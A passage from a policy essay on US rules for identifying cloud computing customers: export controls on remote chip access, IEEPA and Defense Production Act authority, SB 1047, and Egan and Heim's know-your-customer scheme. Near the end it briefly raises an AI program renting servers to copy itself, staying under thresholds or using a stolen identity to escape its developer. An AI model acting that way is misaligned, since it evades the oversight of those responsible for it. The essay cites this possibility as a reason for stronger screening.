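Two deals from before the rule show how the headquarters test would work. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, got access to the chips through a data centre in Norway. Nscale, a British company, operated the data centre, and the customer on paper was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary.

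The 2024 proposal would not have applied here, at least if Nscale used its own machines, because Nscale isn't an American provider. The 2026 rule takes Spring's parent company into account. At about 36,000 TPP each, 2,000 B200s total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold, so Nscale would need a licence to continue the service past February. However, the exception for recommender systems might apply if ByteDance uses the chips only to recommend videos on TikTok and not for its chatbot.

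The deal also shows why operators have to check ownership. Nothing in the name "Spring (SG) Pte Ltd" points to China. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale didn't directly mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock listing. Nscale presumably knew who its biggest customer was, but a chip seller further up the chain might not.

The second deal is much larger. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, reports that Tencent, another Chinese internet company, is renting 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centres for five years. Neither company has said which chips they are. If they were H100s, they would total about 130 times the threshold.

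Oracle is American, so it might be able to bring chips into Malaysia or Singapore without the new country licence. Section 744.24 would still apply, because it depends on where Tencent's headquarters are rather than Oracle's. If the deal goes ahead and the chips aren't only for recommender systems, Oracle will need a licence.

### A data centre in Virginia

If Tencent rented the same 100,000 chips from Oracle in Virginia, the 2026 rule probably wouldn't apply, although the wording isn't perfectly consistent. Commerce referred to "overseas data centers" in the summary and to data centres "in third countries" in its press release. But in the explanation of section 744.24 it referred to data centres "wherever located", which would seem to include Virginia.

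The rule probably doesn't cover data centres in the United States. A licence is necessary only for an export, a reexport (from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer, which the export regulations define as a change within a foreign country. A chip that goes from an American warehouse to a server hall in Virginia and stays there involves none of these. So "wherever located" more likely means that the rule covers every foreign country, including close allies.

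Linked data centres may be a complication. If Oracle rented Tencent 500 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Toronto, and the two sites ran as one system, the total would exceed the threshold. Shipping the chips to Toronto would then arguably require a licence, even though Toronto alone is under the threshold. Commerce should probably clarify this.

A Chinese company can apparently rent a huge cluster in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24, but would need one to rent a small cluster in Malaysia. The May 2025 guidance may still apply if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise, Commerce would have learned about the Virginia cluster through the federal rule it proposed in 2024 but never finished. The new rule might encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, if American providers have spare chips and are willing to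 accept them as customers.

Congress has considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 export control law to let Commerce regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, even when no chip is exported or transferred. That could cover a customer in Beijing using a machine in Virginia. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, which left it to the Senate. Commerce doesn't appear to have relied on the bill for the November rule.

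### All foreigners, or companies from listed countries

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Never in force, apparently dormant | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Customers | Anyone who isn't a US person | Companies with a headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
| Who has the duty | American cloud providers | Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, including foreign data centre operators |
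| Location of the machines | Anywhere, including the United States | Outside the United States, on the better reading |
| Size | Any size for identity checks; above 10^26 operations, on a fast enough cluster, for training reports under the interim test | Above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s |
| Use | Any use for identity checks; training a model that could help with hacking for reports | Any use except commercial recommender systems |
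| Main duty | Verify the customer, keep records and report large training runs | Check the customer and get a licence |
| Can Commerce stop the work? | Not through a report | Yes, by refusing the licence |

The Seoul company that rents 100,000 H100s in an American data centre would have appeared in a training report under the 2024 proposal. Under the 2026 rule it needs no licence, even if the chips are in Norway, because South Korea isn't on the rule's list of countries. The rule also doesn't cover the hospital in Toronto or the start-up in London, which removes most of the friction with allies that the trade groups complained about.

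The new rule is much stricter for a Beijing company using 1,000 H100s in Norway. In 2024, an American provider would have had to check the company's identity, but the cluster was far too small to require a training report. Now the operator needs a licence whether or not it is American, and Commerce can refuse to grant one.

Companies with complicated ownership are still difficult to classify. Under the 2024 proposal, the Delaware software company whose only owner lives in Minsk had a foreign beneficial owner, so its provider would have had to verify him. Belarus is on the arms-embargo list, but the owner is a person, not a parent company, so the headquarters test seems to depend on where the company has its own head office. It probably passes if its managers work in Delaware, but an operator would be unwise to treat it as American if the Delaware address is only a mailbox and the owner runs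 everything from Minsk.

A headquarters is usually easier to identify than a set of shareholders, since most companies are open about where they are based, but it can move. If a Chinese start-up with no parent company relocated its head office and founders to Singapore, an operator would have to decide whether the move was real. The old definition had the opposite weakness of being too broad, because it treated the start-up as foreign in either country, along with every company in Singapore that had no ties to China.

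Commerce also learns different things under the two designs. Training reports would have covered very large runs by customers from any foreign country, but might have arrived after a run had started. Licence applications cover planned rentals, can include running a model as well as training one, and are due before the service begins. But Commerce gets an application only if the operator notices that the customer is from a listed country, so it gets nothing about the Seoul company.

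## Did the law require a foreign-only rule?

The simplest explanation for the focus on foreign customers is legal. Trump and Biden created the cloud rules by executive order under IEEPA, which gives a president power over dealings that involve foreigners. On this view, the presidents left out American customers because they lacked the power to include them, not because they had decided those customers were safe to ignore.

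This explanation is mostly right for the identity checks. It works less well for the reports on AI training, because Biden used another statute that covers Americans a few paragraphs earlier in the same order.

### What IEEPA covers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) limits which threats a president can act against and which property the president can regulate. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings with "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

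Sanctions regulations under IEEPA usually define property to include contracts and services. The programmer in Oslo, a Norwegian national, has a contract to use an American company's server. That contract gives her an interest in the account, so the president can regulate the provider's dealings with her.

If an American programmer in Ohio has an account with an American provider, perhaps using a server in Virginia, no foreigner has an interest in the account. IEEPA therefore gives the president no obvious power over it, whatever emergency he declares. If the programmer hacks American companies on his own initiative, the threat isn't foreign either.

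IEEPA also lets the president require "any person" to keep full records of a covered transaction and report on it before, during or after it takes place. That person can be American, so the president can impose these duties on US cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Because reports can be required in advance, a report on training an AI model could be due before the training starts.

The same paragraph covers information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the president's measures, which gives him some power to ask about Americans. A provider can't find its foreign customers without asking everyone, so demanding some evidence from people who claim to be American is arguably necessary. One could even argue that hackers pose as Americans so well that only a full identity check on everybody will catch them. A court might accept that argument, but most of the records would be about people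 whose accounts IEEPA doesn't otherwise cover.

That argument doesn't work for training reports. Once a provider has established that a customer is a San Francisco laboratory with only American owners, reporting its training run to Commerce won't help identify foreigners.

In other respects, the presidents and Commerce did not go as far as IEEPA allows. The Russian in the Virginia hotel is a foreign national with an interest in his account, so IEEPA covers him, but Trump exempted anyone located in the United States. Commerce also chose the 25 percent ownership threshold, which is not in IEEPA. It's debatable whether the five owners in Minsk have an interest in their Delaware company's cloud account, since a company normally owns its own property. But if the company is only a shell through which they rent servers, the case for covering it is fairly strong.

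A president could try to stretch "any interest" much further and claim power over nearly all the cloud accounts of most large American companies, because they have some foreign shareholders. A court would probably reject this reading because it would remove most of the limit on that power.

IEEPA also has exceptions. The president can't use it to regulate personal communications in which nothing of value changes hands, or the import and export of "informational materials" such as books and films. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo on how far existing law could support AI regulation, finds it uncertain whether these exceptions protect sending model weights abroad. The exceptions don't seem to block identity checks on people who rent servers, but they might block a rule that stopped a foreign customer from downloading its finished model.

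### The 2026 ruling on tariffs

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't let a president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on his power under the law to "regulate" imports, but the Court held that this power doesn't include tariffs.

The relevant clause of IEEPA has nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority noted that the eight verbs other than "regulate" don't let a president raise revenue. They cover actions he might take "in sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce".

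The cloud rules should survive this reasoning. Identity checks raise no revenue, and Congress wrote the record-keeping power into IEEPA explicitly. The special measures, which ban or restrict accounts, rely on the power to "prohibit", which the statute also includes. Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the great majority of IEEPA sanctions will survive. It doesn't mention cloud computing, and nobody appears to have applied the ruling to the cloud rules yet.

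The major questions doctrine still poses some risk. Under it, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it uses a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also relied on it. According to Cleary Trade Watch, their willingness to apply it to foreign affairs could encourage challenges to other national security regulations.

A cloud company could make this argument, since requiring a whole industry to identify its foreign customers is an unusual use of IEEPA. But the case would be hard to win. Roberts called the consequences of the tariffs "astonishing", whereas Commerce's highest estimate of the cloud rules' cost was $171.7 million a year. Also, only three of the nine justices relied on the doctrine.

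The ruling would cause more trouble for a president who tried to extend the cloud rules to Americans under IEEPA. The programmer in Ohio is not a foreign actor, and he isn't engaged in foreign commerce when he rents a server in Virginia. Justice Jackson, writing only for herself, added that Congress had meant to delegate power over "foreign property transactions". All this makes the caution of Trump's lawyers in 2021 look sensible, though they couldn't have known of it then.

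The 2026 remote-access rule doesn't depend on the outcome, because Commerce based it on the Export Control Reform Act.

### How Trump adapted the bank rules

Banks check their American customers because Congress required it. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, directs the Treasury to make financial institutions verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, as far as is reasonable and practicable. Section 311, which is about foreign threats, lets the Treasury impose "special measures" against foreign countries, foreign banks and certain kinds of transactions or accounts that it considers a serious money-laundering risk.

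The law firm Steptoe called the special measures in the 2021 order "roughly analogous" to section 311, and also compared the order to the identity rules for banks. The resemblance is closer than that suggests. In the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), Trump used much of the same structure and some nearly identical wording:

| | USA PATRIOT Act | 2021 order |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity to verify | Any person seeking to open an account | A foreign person who obtains an account |
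| What the regulator must consider | Types of account, methods of opening them and the identifying information available | The same, plus the burden on providers |
| Possible exemptions | Institutions or types of account | Providers, types of account or customers |
| Targets of special measures | Foreign countries and banks, and certain transactions and accounts | Foreign countries and foreign persons |
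| Standard for using special measures | "Reasonable grounds" for concluding that there is a serious money-laundering concern | "Reasonable grounds" for concluding that there is a pattern of hacking, or a significant number of offenders in a country |
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An emergency order under IEEPA |

Trump even kept some of the smaller factors from section 311, such as whether the foreign country has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States and whether a measure would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. Four of the five special measures in section 311 make banks keep records or collect information, and the fifth bans or restricts certain accounts. Trump left out the four milder measures, and both of his own resemble the fifth.

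The main change is whose identity must be verified. Trump could use section 311 almost as it stood because its targets were already foreign, but he had to narrow section 326 to fit IEEPA. His opening paragraph refers to verifying "persons", while the instruction itself refers to "a foreign person". Someone may have adapted the instruction to IEEPA and missed the introduction, though loose drafting is just as possible.

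Narrowing the rule to foreign customers meant that a foreigner could exempt his cloud account by pretending to be American. Banks mostly avoid this problem because they have to verify both Americans and foreigners. A bank may accept a passport number from a foreigner, but if he pretended to be American, the bank would ask him for a taxpayer number, which he may not have.

The legal explanation also makes sense of Commerce's decision not to verify all customers, as commenters had generally wanted in 2021. Trump hadn't told it to verify Americans, and IEEPA would have been a weak basis for doing so.

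Either president could have asked Congress for a cloud version of section 326. Trump signed his order on his last full day in office, when it was too late to seek legislation. Biden had been in office for nearly three years when he signed his, so IEEPA's limits are a weaker excuse for him.

### Americans reporting on themselves

To get information about large AI models in the United States, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 lets the president demand information, reports and records from "any person" as needed to administer the act, and it does not require a foreign interest.

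On January 26, 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing potential dual-use foundation models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). An American company would have had to notify Commerce if it planned, within six months, either to:

- train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or
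- acquire or develop a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

Companies would have filed these notices every quarter. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies.

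This was stricter in one respect than the interim test for foreign customers, which also required a fast cluster. The Seoul company with 25,000 H100s falls outside that test, but an American company training the same model on the same number of chips would have had to report itself.

The definition of a "covered U.S. person" was almost identical to Trump's definition of a US person, so Commerce's two proposals fit together fairly neatly. Americans would report on themselves, and cloud providers would report on foreigners who rented their machines. Commerce did fix one ambiguity by specifying that a "person located in the United States" means an individual, so the English company with a small Boston office wouldn't have had to file the reports required of Americans.

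The developer reports would have given Commerce a lot of information that cloud providers don't have. Companies would have had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The tests would have covered whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself. Companies would also have described who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. The reporting rule would have applied even to developers such as Google that train on their own machines and don't need a cloud provider.

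However, the cloud rules would have given Commerce a source of information other than the developer. A cloud provider can see that a customer is using 100,000 chips even if the customer does not report it, whereas the Defense Production Act proposal relied on developers to report their own activity. The cloud rules would also have covered ordinary hackers using one cheap server, who fall outside a survey of the AI industry, and would have given Commerce a foreign customer's payment details and location.

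Cloud companies would have had to notify Commerce of their large clusters too. The proposal listed topics for Commerce's follow-up questions but allowed others, including "activities or risks" that concerned national security. So Commerce could apparently have asked a cloud company which customers, including American ones, were using a large cluster. It didn't propose to ask this routinely, but the possibility is relevant to whether the law required a foreign-only rule.

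### Could the Defense Production Act have covered American cloud customers?

Lawyers and politicians have mostly argued about the developer reports, but many of their arguments also apply to cloud customers. LawAI thinks section 705 could in theory support many kinds of efforts to track AI hardware and the development of AI models. It considers the main public objections legally dubious, including the claim that the act is about production rather than restriction.

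A better objection is that Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, such as a 2022 assessment of communications technology supply chains. LawAI acknowledges that a duty to keep reporting indefinitely is unusual. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark isn't binding, but it shows that concern about presidential overreach predates the act's use for AI.

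Some members of Congress shared that worry. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the House oversight committee was divided over whether Biden had abused the act. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, asked Congress in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* to define the permitted uses more narrowly and to approve new interpretations.

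The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out that a lot depends on what "national defense" means. The act's definition covers military production, homeland security and "any directly related activity", among other things. Commerce argued in September 2024 that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were starting to rely on AI models. It said the government therefore needed to know which American companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure.

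That argument extends to the largest American cloud customers. If Commerce may ask who has the hardware to train these models, it can probably ask cloud companies who is renting that hardware. A one-off survey of customers using, say, more than 10,000 H100s would look much like an ordinary industry study. A permanent duty to report each large American training run would be easier to challenge than a one-off survey, but no easier than the quarterly reports that Commerce proposed.

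Identity checks on every American who rents a server are much harder to justify under Section 705, which lets the government collect information. It covers reports and record-keeping, but it doesn't clearly let Commerce make a provider inspect passports or turn away customers. It would also be hard to argue that assessing the defence industry requires the name of everyone with a cheap server.

The law therefore explains why the identity checks were foreign-only much better than it explains why the training reports were. Biden would almost certainly have needed a new act of Congress to make cloud providers check all their customers as banks do. But he could probably have asked providers to report large American training runs under the same act he used for developers, with some risk of losing in court.

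Biden might not have bothered for practical reasons. Developers know more about their models than any provider does, so a second report from the provider would mainly help catch a developer who lied or stayed silent. With at most 15 companies involved, all rich and well known, that risk may not have seemed pressing. Rules about foreigners also attracted less opposition. LawAI found Biden's use of IEEPA "considerably less controversial" than his use of the Defense Production Act.

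IEEPA's limits also don't bind legislators. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required checks on customers of large computing clusters regardless of nationality, but the governor vetoed it. In Congress, the Remote Access Security Act would cover only foreign persons, though its sponsors could have written a broader bill.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, which ended both the American reporting programme and the foreign training reports. Trump's own 2021 order is still in force because he has kept renewing the national emergency it depends on. The only instruction to identify cloud customers that remains from the two orders is therefore about foreigners.

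Revoking Biden's order didn't remove the power to survey American AI companies. Commerce had also cited a 2012 order that delegates powers under the Defense Production Act. Trump could have let the department keep surveying them on that basis, at least until September 2025, when the act's 2019 renewal was due to expire. Any use of section 705 after that depends on a further renewal. In 2026, Lawfare, a website about national security law, still included the act on a shortlist of laws that might let a president require government vetting of AI models, but it dismissed IEEPA as a basis.

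Trump's 2026 Executive Order 14409 aims to expand national security oversight of advanced AI models without requiring a licence or advance approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order created a category of "covered frontier models", which the government hopes to examine early, but American developers can decline to take part.

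## Should domestic customers be screened too?

Congress could require checks on American customers even if a president acting under IEEPA can't. Whether it should depends a lot on which customers the checks would cover. It could have providers screen every account, including that of someone in Ohio who rents a small server for a personal website, mainly to catch hackers. Or it could have them screen only those customers, American or foreign, who rent enough computing to train one of the largest AI models. The main purpose then would be to find out who is building powerful AI.

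### Egan and Heim's scheme for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made a detailed case for screening very large users. Egan and Heim worried that Chinese companies could rent American chips they couldn't legally buy, and that future AI models might help people make biological weapons, automate cyber attacks, or cause unexpected harm. Only the first worry is about foreigners, but Egan and Heim wanted the same checks to address both.

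Under their scheme, a cloud provider adds up the computing each customer uses, which it can do from billing records. It sets warnings for when a customer reaches, say, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider would:

- collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, tax number, directors and board members
- collect the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners
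- check these details against government registries
- ask what the computing is for
- keep watching for changes, such as a customer who planned to run a finished model but seems to be training a new one

A customer who reaches the threshold without completing the check loses access.

The provider records nationality but checks every customer above the threshold, including Americans. Foreign ties matter more when the provider decides whom to report to the government. Egan and Heim suggested reporting customers who match a "high-risk" profile, which might include sanctioned companies and those with strong links to a country of concern. But their list of possible factors also includes unclear funding and a request for far more computing than today's leading models typically need, which an American laboratory could make by planning the biggest training run so far.

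They suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, a fifth of Biden's threshold. At the speed and price assumed earlier for the Seoul company, that would take about 14 million H100-hours and cost $28 million, which many companies can now afford.

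Egan and Heim expected this and wanted regular reviews of the threshold. They wrote that training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months, which means three to six doublings over three years. A threshold that kept pace would now be between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Raising it would keep the number of screened customers small, but a model as capable as GPT-4 doesn't become safer because larger ones exist. They accepted that better training methods might justify lowering the threshold, and that society's growing ability to cope with AI might justify raising it.

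They also suggested combining the two kinds of screening, with light checks on all accounts under Trump's 2021 order and thorough checks above the threshold. If the order didn't give Commerce enough authority, they thought a new executive order might. That seems too optimistic about screening American customers, since a president can't use an executive order to give himself a power Congress hasn't granted.

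### California's bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, mostly set out duties for AI developers. But section 22604 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a "covered model". The bill defined a cluster by the same network and computing speeds as Biden's interim test. Until 2027, a covered model meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a large enough fine-tune of one.

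The section doesn't mention citizenship, residence or foreign ownership. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its requirements "know your customer". The operator would have collected the customer's identity, contact details, source of payment and business purpose, and assessed whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have logged the IP addresses the customer connected from and kept these records for seven years.

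A San Francisco laboratory and the Seoul company would therefore have faced the same checks for renting 100,000 H100s. A company renting that many chips to run a finished chatbot would have faced them too, because the test was whether the computing "would be sufficient" to train a covered model.

California's bill might also have covered the Seoul company when it rented only 25,000 chips, which fell outside Biden's interim test. The operator's cluster had to be fast enough, but the customer did not have to rent all of it. The company's run would also have met the cost test, at about $139 million. But if the market price fell from the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier to below about $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and no longer meet that test.

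The bill was stronger on identification than on verification or reporting. Its only clear requirement to validate a customer's details applied when the customer came back for another large block of computing. The state's attorney general could have requested records but wouldn't have received regular reports. But operators would have had to be able to promptly shut down a customer's training or running of models, which Commerce's 2024 proposal didn't require.

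The fines were small for this industry. An operator's first violation would have cost at most $50,000, about 0.04 percent of the Seoul company's bill, though the attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order. Egan and Heim describe how American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. That fine was ten times California's maximum for a first violation, even before adjusting for inflation.

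Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models because smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He said that regulating only the large ones could give the public "a false sense of security" (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

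This is a reasonable objection to relying on a compute threshold alone. Egan and Heim concede that some less advanced models, which need far less computing, already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They would handle those risks with other safeguards, because reports on every model would overwhelm the government and burden the industry. But Newsom's argument doesn't support a foreign-only rule. If small models are dangerous, that is a reason to lower the threshold or add another test for American and foreign developers alike.

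### What the public told Commerce

The best evidence of public support for screening every account comes from the 2021 comments on Trump's order, in which Commerce found general support for verifying all prospective customers. This evidence isn't very strong. There were few comments, and because Commerce had asked about verifying foreigners, some commenters may have meant all prospective foreign customers.

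The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, had an aim unrelated to hacking. It wanted robust checks on foreign customers to help find the operators of pirate websites, according to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*. ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) saw some merit in identity checks but called them complex and warned that they create new risks.

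The 2024 proposal met more opposition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's order, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the whole proposal. However, CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, called identity checks on foreign customers an "important and appropriate first step" and recommended that Commerce start with them.

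The coalition argued against having any rule on the grounds that providers would end up checking everyone, but the same complaint could have supported an openly universal rule. The coalition also doubted that IEEPA lets Commerce regulate dealings entirely among US persons.

### Proving identity or proving status

A universal rule would spare domestic customers from having to prove that they are US persons, as they must under a foreign-only rule. Proving that is harder than proving a name. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, pointed out that a driver's licence isn't enough, because foreign visitors can get one too. It thought providers would effectively have to ask for passports or green cards.

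The group overstated this a bit, because it left out the part of Commerce's definition that makes anyone located in the United States a US person. But a licence doesn't show where its holder is today, either. If the provider had to verify everyone, a licence would often be enough, because the provider would need to know the customer's identity, not his legal status. A universal identity check could therefore let Americans submit less sensitive documents than a strictly enforced foreign-only rule would.

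A universal rule would also spare providers from having to decide whether a Russian who had stayed in a Virginia hotel was still a US person after flying home, or whether a small Boston office made an English company American. A hacker could no longer avoid the check by ticking a box saying he was American.

Screening domestic customers might also reduce objections from allies. People who briefed NSTAC, the presidential advisory committee, warned that Europeans could see Trump's order as a surveillance programme that discriminates against them. If Americans had to pass the same checks, Europeans would find it harder to call the order discriminatory, though they could still object to the surveillance.

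These are good arguments for a universal rule over a foreign-only one. They don't show that either is better than having no identity checks.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

Suppose an American whistleblower rents a server to publish documents about her employer. Her provider may already have her email address and card number, but if it had to screen every account, it might also have a copy of her driver's licence. The Consumer Choice Center told Commerce that identity requirements for cloud customers threaten free speech online, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned against making everyone "get a license to use the Internet".

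A supporter of universal checks could reply that the whistleblower would still be anonymous to her readers. Only the provider would know her name, and investigators would normally need legal process to get it. Banks keep similar records about nearly everyone.

The comparison with banks is limited because people publish things through cloud services, which they don't usually do through bank accounts. The Center for Democracy & Technology also warned that stores of customer data would attract hackers, and that journalists and dissidents were especially vulnerable. One person who briefed NSTAC expected some people under authoritarian governments to avoid American servers for fear that their own security services would obtain their data.

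Other groups would also want to use the records. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Stricter Online Identity Checks to Catch Pirates* reports that the film studios want hosting companies, domain registrars and others to verify their customers, partly to make it easier to pursue pirate sites. That may be a legitimate aim, but it shows how a database built to catch hackers could be used in ordinary lawsuits.

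The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that providers promptly destroy American customers' documents after confirming their status. This works under a foreign-only rule, because the provider doesn't need to know anything else about them. It would work less well under a universal rule meant to trace hackers, because the provider would have to keep at least each customer's name and address. So although a universal rule might require less sensitive documents from Americans, providers would probably keep more information about them for longer.

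Most of these problems disappear if providers screen only very large users. Whistleblowers wouldn't be screened, for example, because they don't need 100,000 chips to publish documents. Nearly all the screened customers would be companies, and SB 1047 let operators ask for corporate contact details that didn't identify a particular person. Egan and Heim's list is more intrusive, since it includes home addresses and birth dates, but it would affect very few people. Neither scheme requires the provider to read a customer's code or data.

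The remaining privacy objection is based on the Stored Communications Act, which generally requires government agencies to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before making online storage and computing services hand over customer records. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that Commerce's training reports would force providers to break this law, and that IEEPA's general powers couldn't override it. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, raised the same conflict.

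Limiting reports to the largest customers doesn't solve this, because Commerce's training reports were already limited that way. If the objection is right, it also applies to reports on American laboratories, including the high-risk reports that Egan and Heim proposed. California's bill might have had a similar problem, because it would have let the attorney general demand records "upon request", and the Act also binds state governments.

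This objection, however, applies only to reporting customers, not to identifying or verifying them. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that requiring providers to keep records was lawful under the Act. Providers could check their largest customers and wait for a subpoena before disclosing records, or Congress could write an exception for reports on very large training runs. Commerce never finished its rule, so the courts haven't had to decide whether the objection is right.

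### Cost and lost business

The Chamber of Commerce called know-your-customer requirements costly, especially for small businesses. Screening every account would increase that cost. If American providers had to check, for illustration, ten million domestic accounts, they would spend $390 million at the Commerce Department's estimate of $39 per check. That is more than twice the department's highest estimate of the annual cost of the whole 2024 proposal.

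The inconvenience could matter more than the direct cost. People expect to open a cloud account in minutes, which NSTAC's briefers saw as an important difference from banking. One company told the committee that another government's identity checks had significantly hurt its business there, because customers didn't want to provide the extra information. Other briefers feared that American checks would mainly benefit Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

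That fear is more convincing for customers in emerging markets than for the programmer in Ohio. He probably wouldn't move his website to Huawei to avoid showing a driver's licence, but he could easily move it to a European host.

A compromise would be to check only business customers. ITIF noted in 2021 that the European Union was considering such a rule. Exempting consumers would reduce the cost and protect most bloggers, but a hacker could sign up as a consumer.

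For very large users, the cost of the check itself hardly matters. Even at $4,500, the highest price in the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's survey of bank reviews, a check would add about 0.003 percent to the cost of a $139 million training run.

Delay could be expensive, though. The same bank reviews took at least 31 days. If 100,000 H100s stood idle for 31 days at $2 an hour each, the lost rent would be about $149 million, more than the price of the run. Egan and Heim answer that customers on this scale usually have to request chips in advance and negotiate with a sales team. The provider can check them during the negotiations, and may already do something similar to make sure they can pay.

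Some large customers might still go abroad, although clusters of 100,000 chips are much harder to find than cheap web hosting. Egan and Heim acknowledged that unilateral American rules could push customers towards countries with lighter regulation, and recommended working with countries that have many data centres, starting with Japan and European countries.

### Stolen and borrowed identities

In its 2023 report, NSTAC had doubts about identity checks partly because they are easy to evade. The most worrying hackers, such as those working for governments, are also the best at posing as Americans. They can use an American internet address, phone number and street address, or break into someone else's server.

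A universal check would catch a hacker who merely claims to be American, but not one with a convincing American identity. It also wouldn't stop the Moscow hacker from taking over a real customer's account, or an American from renting a server for him. NSTAC's briefers warned that checks could enlarge the market for stolen identities, so honest customers might suffer more fraud.

The report warrants some caution, partly because cloud companies were helping to judge a rule that would cost them money. Executives from Amazon and Broadcom led the subcommittee that wrote it, and its members included people from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The White House had also asked for a study of voluntary measures. The full committee approved the report unanimously, according to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023). At that meeting, Hock Tan of Broadcom described the finding more mildly,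 saying that identity checks "alone" were unlikely to reduce abuse.

Nobody has shown that identity checks would work, but NSTAC's conclusion that they probably wouldn't relies largely on its briefers' opinions. NSTAC received no rigorous studies comparing the possible approaches. Some government officials told it that standardised customer data would help them monitor threats, but at least one admitted having no data on whether identity checks would be useful.

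The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) favoured making Commerce's exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes more workable through minimum standards, time to set up a programme, and a fair process before Commerce could revoke an exemption. Monitoring accounts through such programmes seems a better first response to hacking than collecting millions of driver's licences.

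Egan and Heim suggest in a footnote that an AI program might try to rent computers to copy itself, and they want checks to ensure that every customer is a real legal entity. But running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the program could stay well below their threshold. This is an argument for screening every account, although a program capable of escaping its developer might also be able to use a stolen identity.

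Hiding behind a stolen identity is much harder when renting a huge cluster. A hacker might get a small server with a stolen login, but a request for 100,000 chips on a dormant account would attract attention. The more realistic dangers are shell companies and customers who split a training run between providers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

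Egan and Heim also hoped that a new federal requirement for companies to disclose their owners would make shell companies easier to detect. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States. Providers can still ask American shell companies who owns them, but they can't check the answers against federal ownership records.

A Microsoft executive chaired NSTAC when the committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to stop foreign hackers, and Egan and Heim cite Microsoft as an early supporter of customer checks for advanced AI. These views are compatible because the two kinds of checks are aimed at very different customers.

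### Developers the government already knows

One could also argue that American AI developers don't need to be screened because the government already knows who they are. This is largely true of the biggest ones, such as OpenAI, whose leaders are publicly known.

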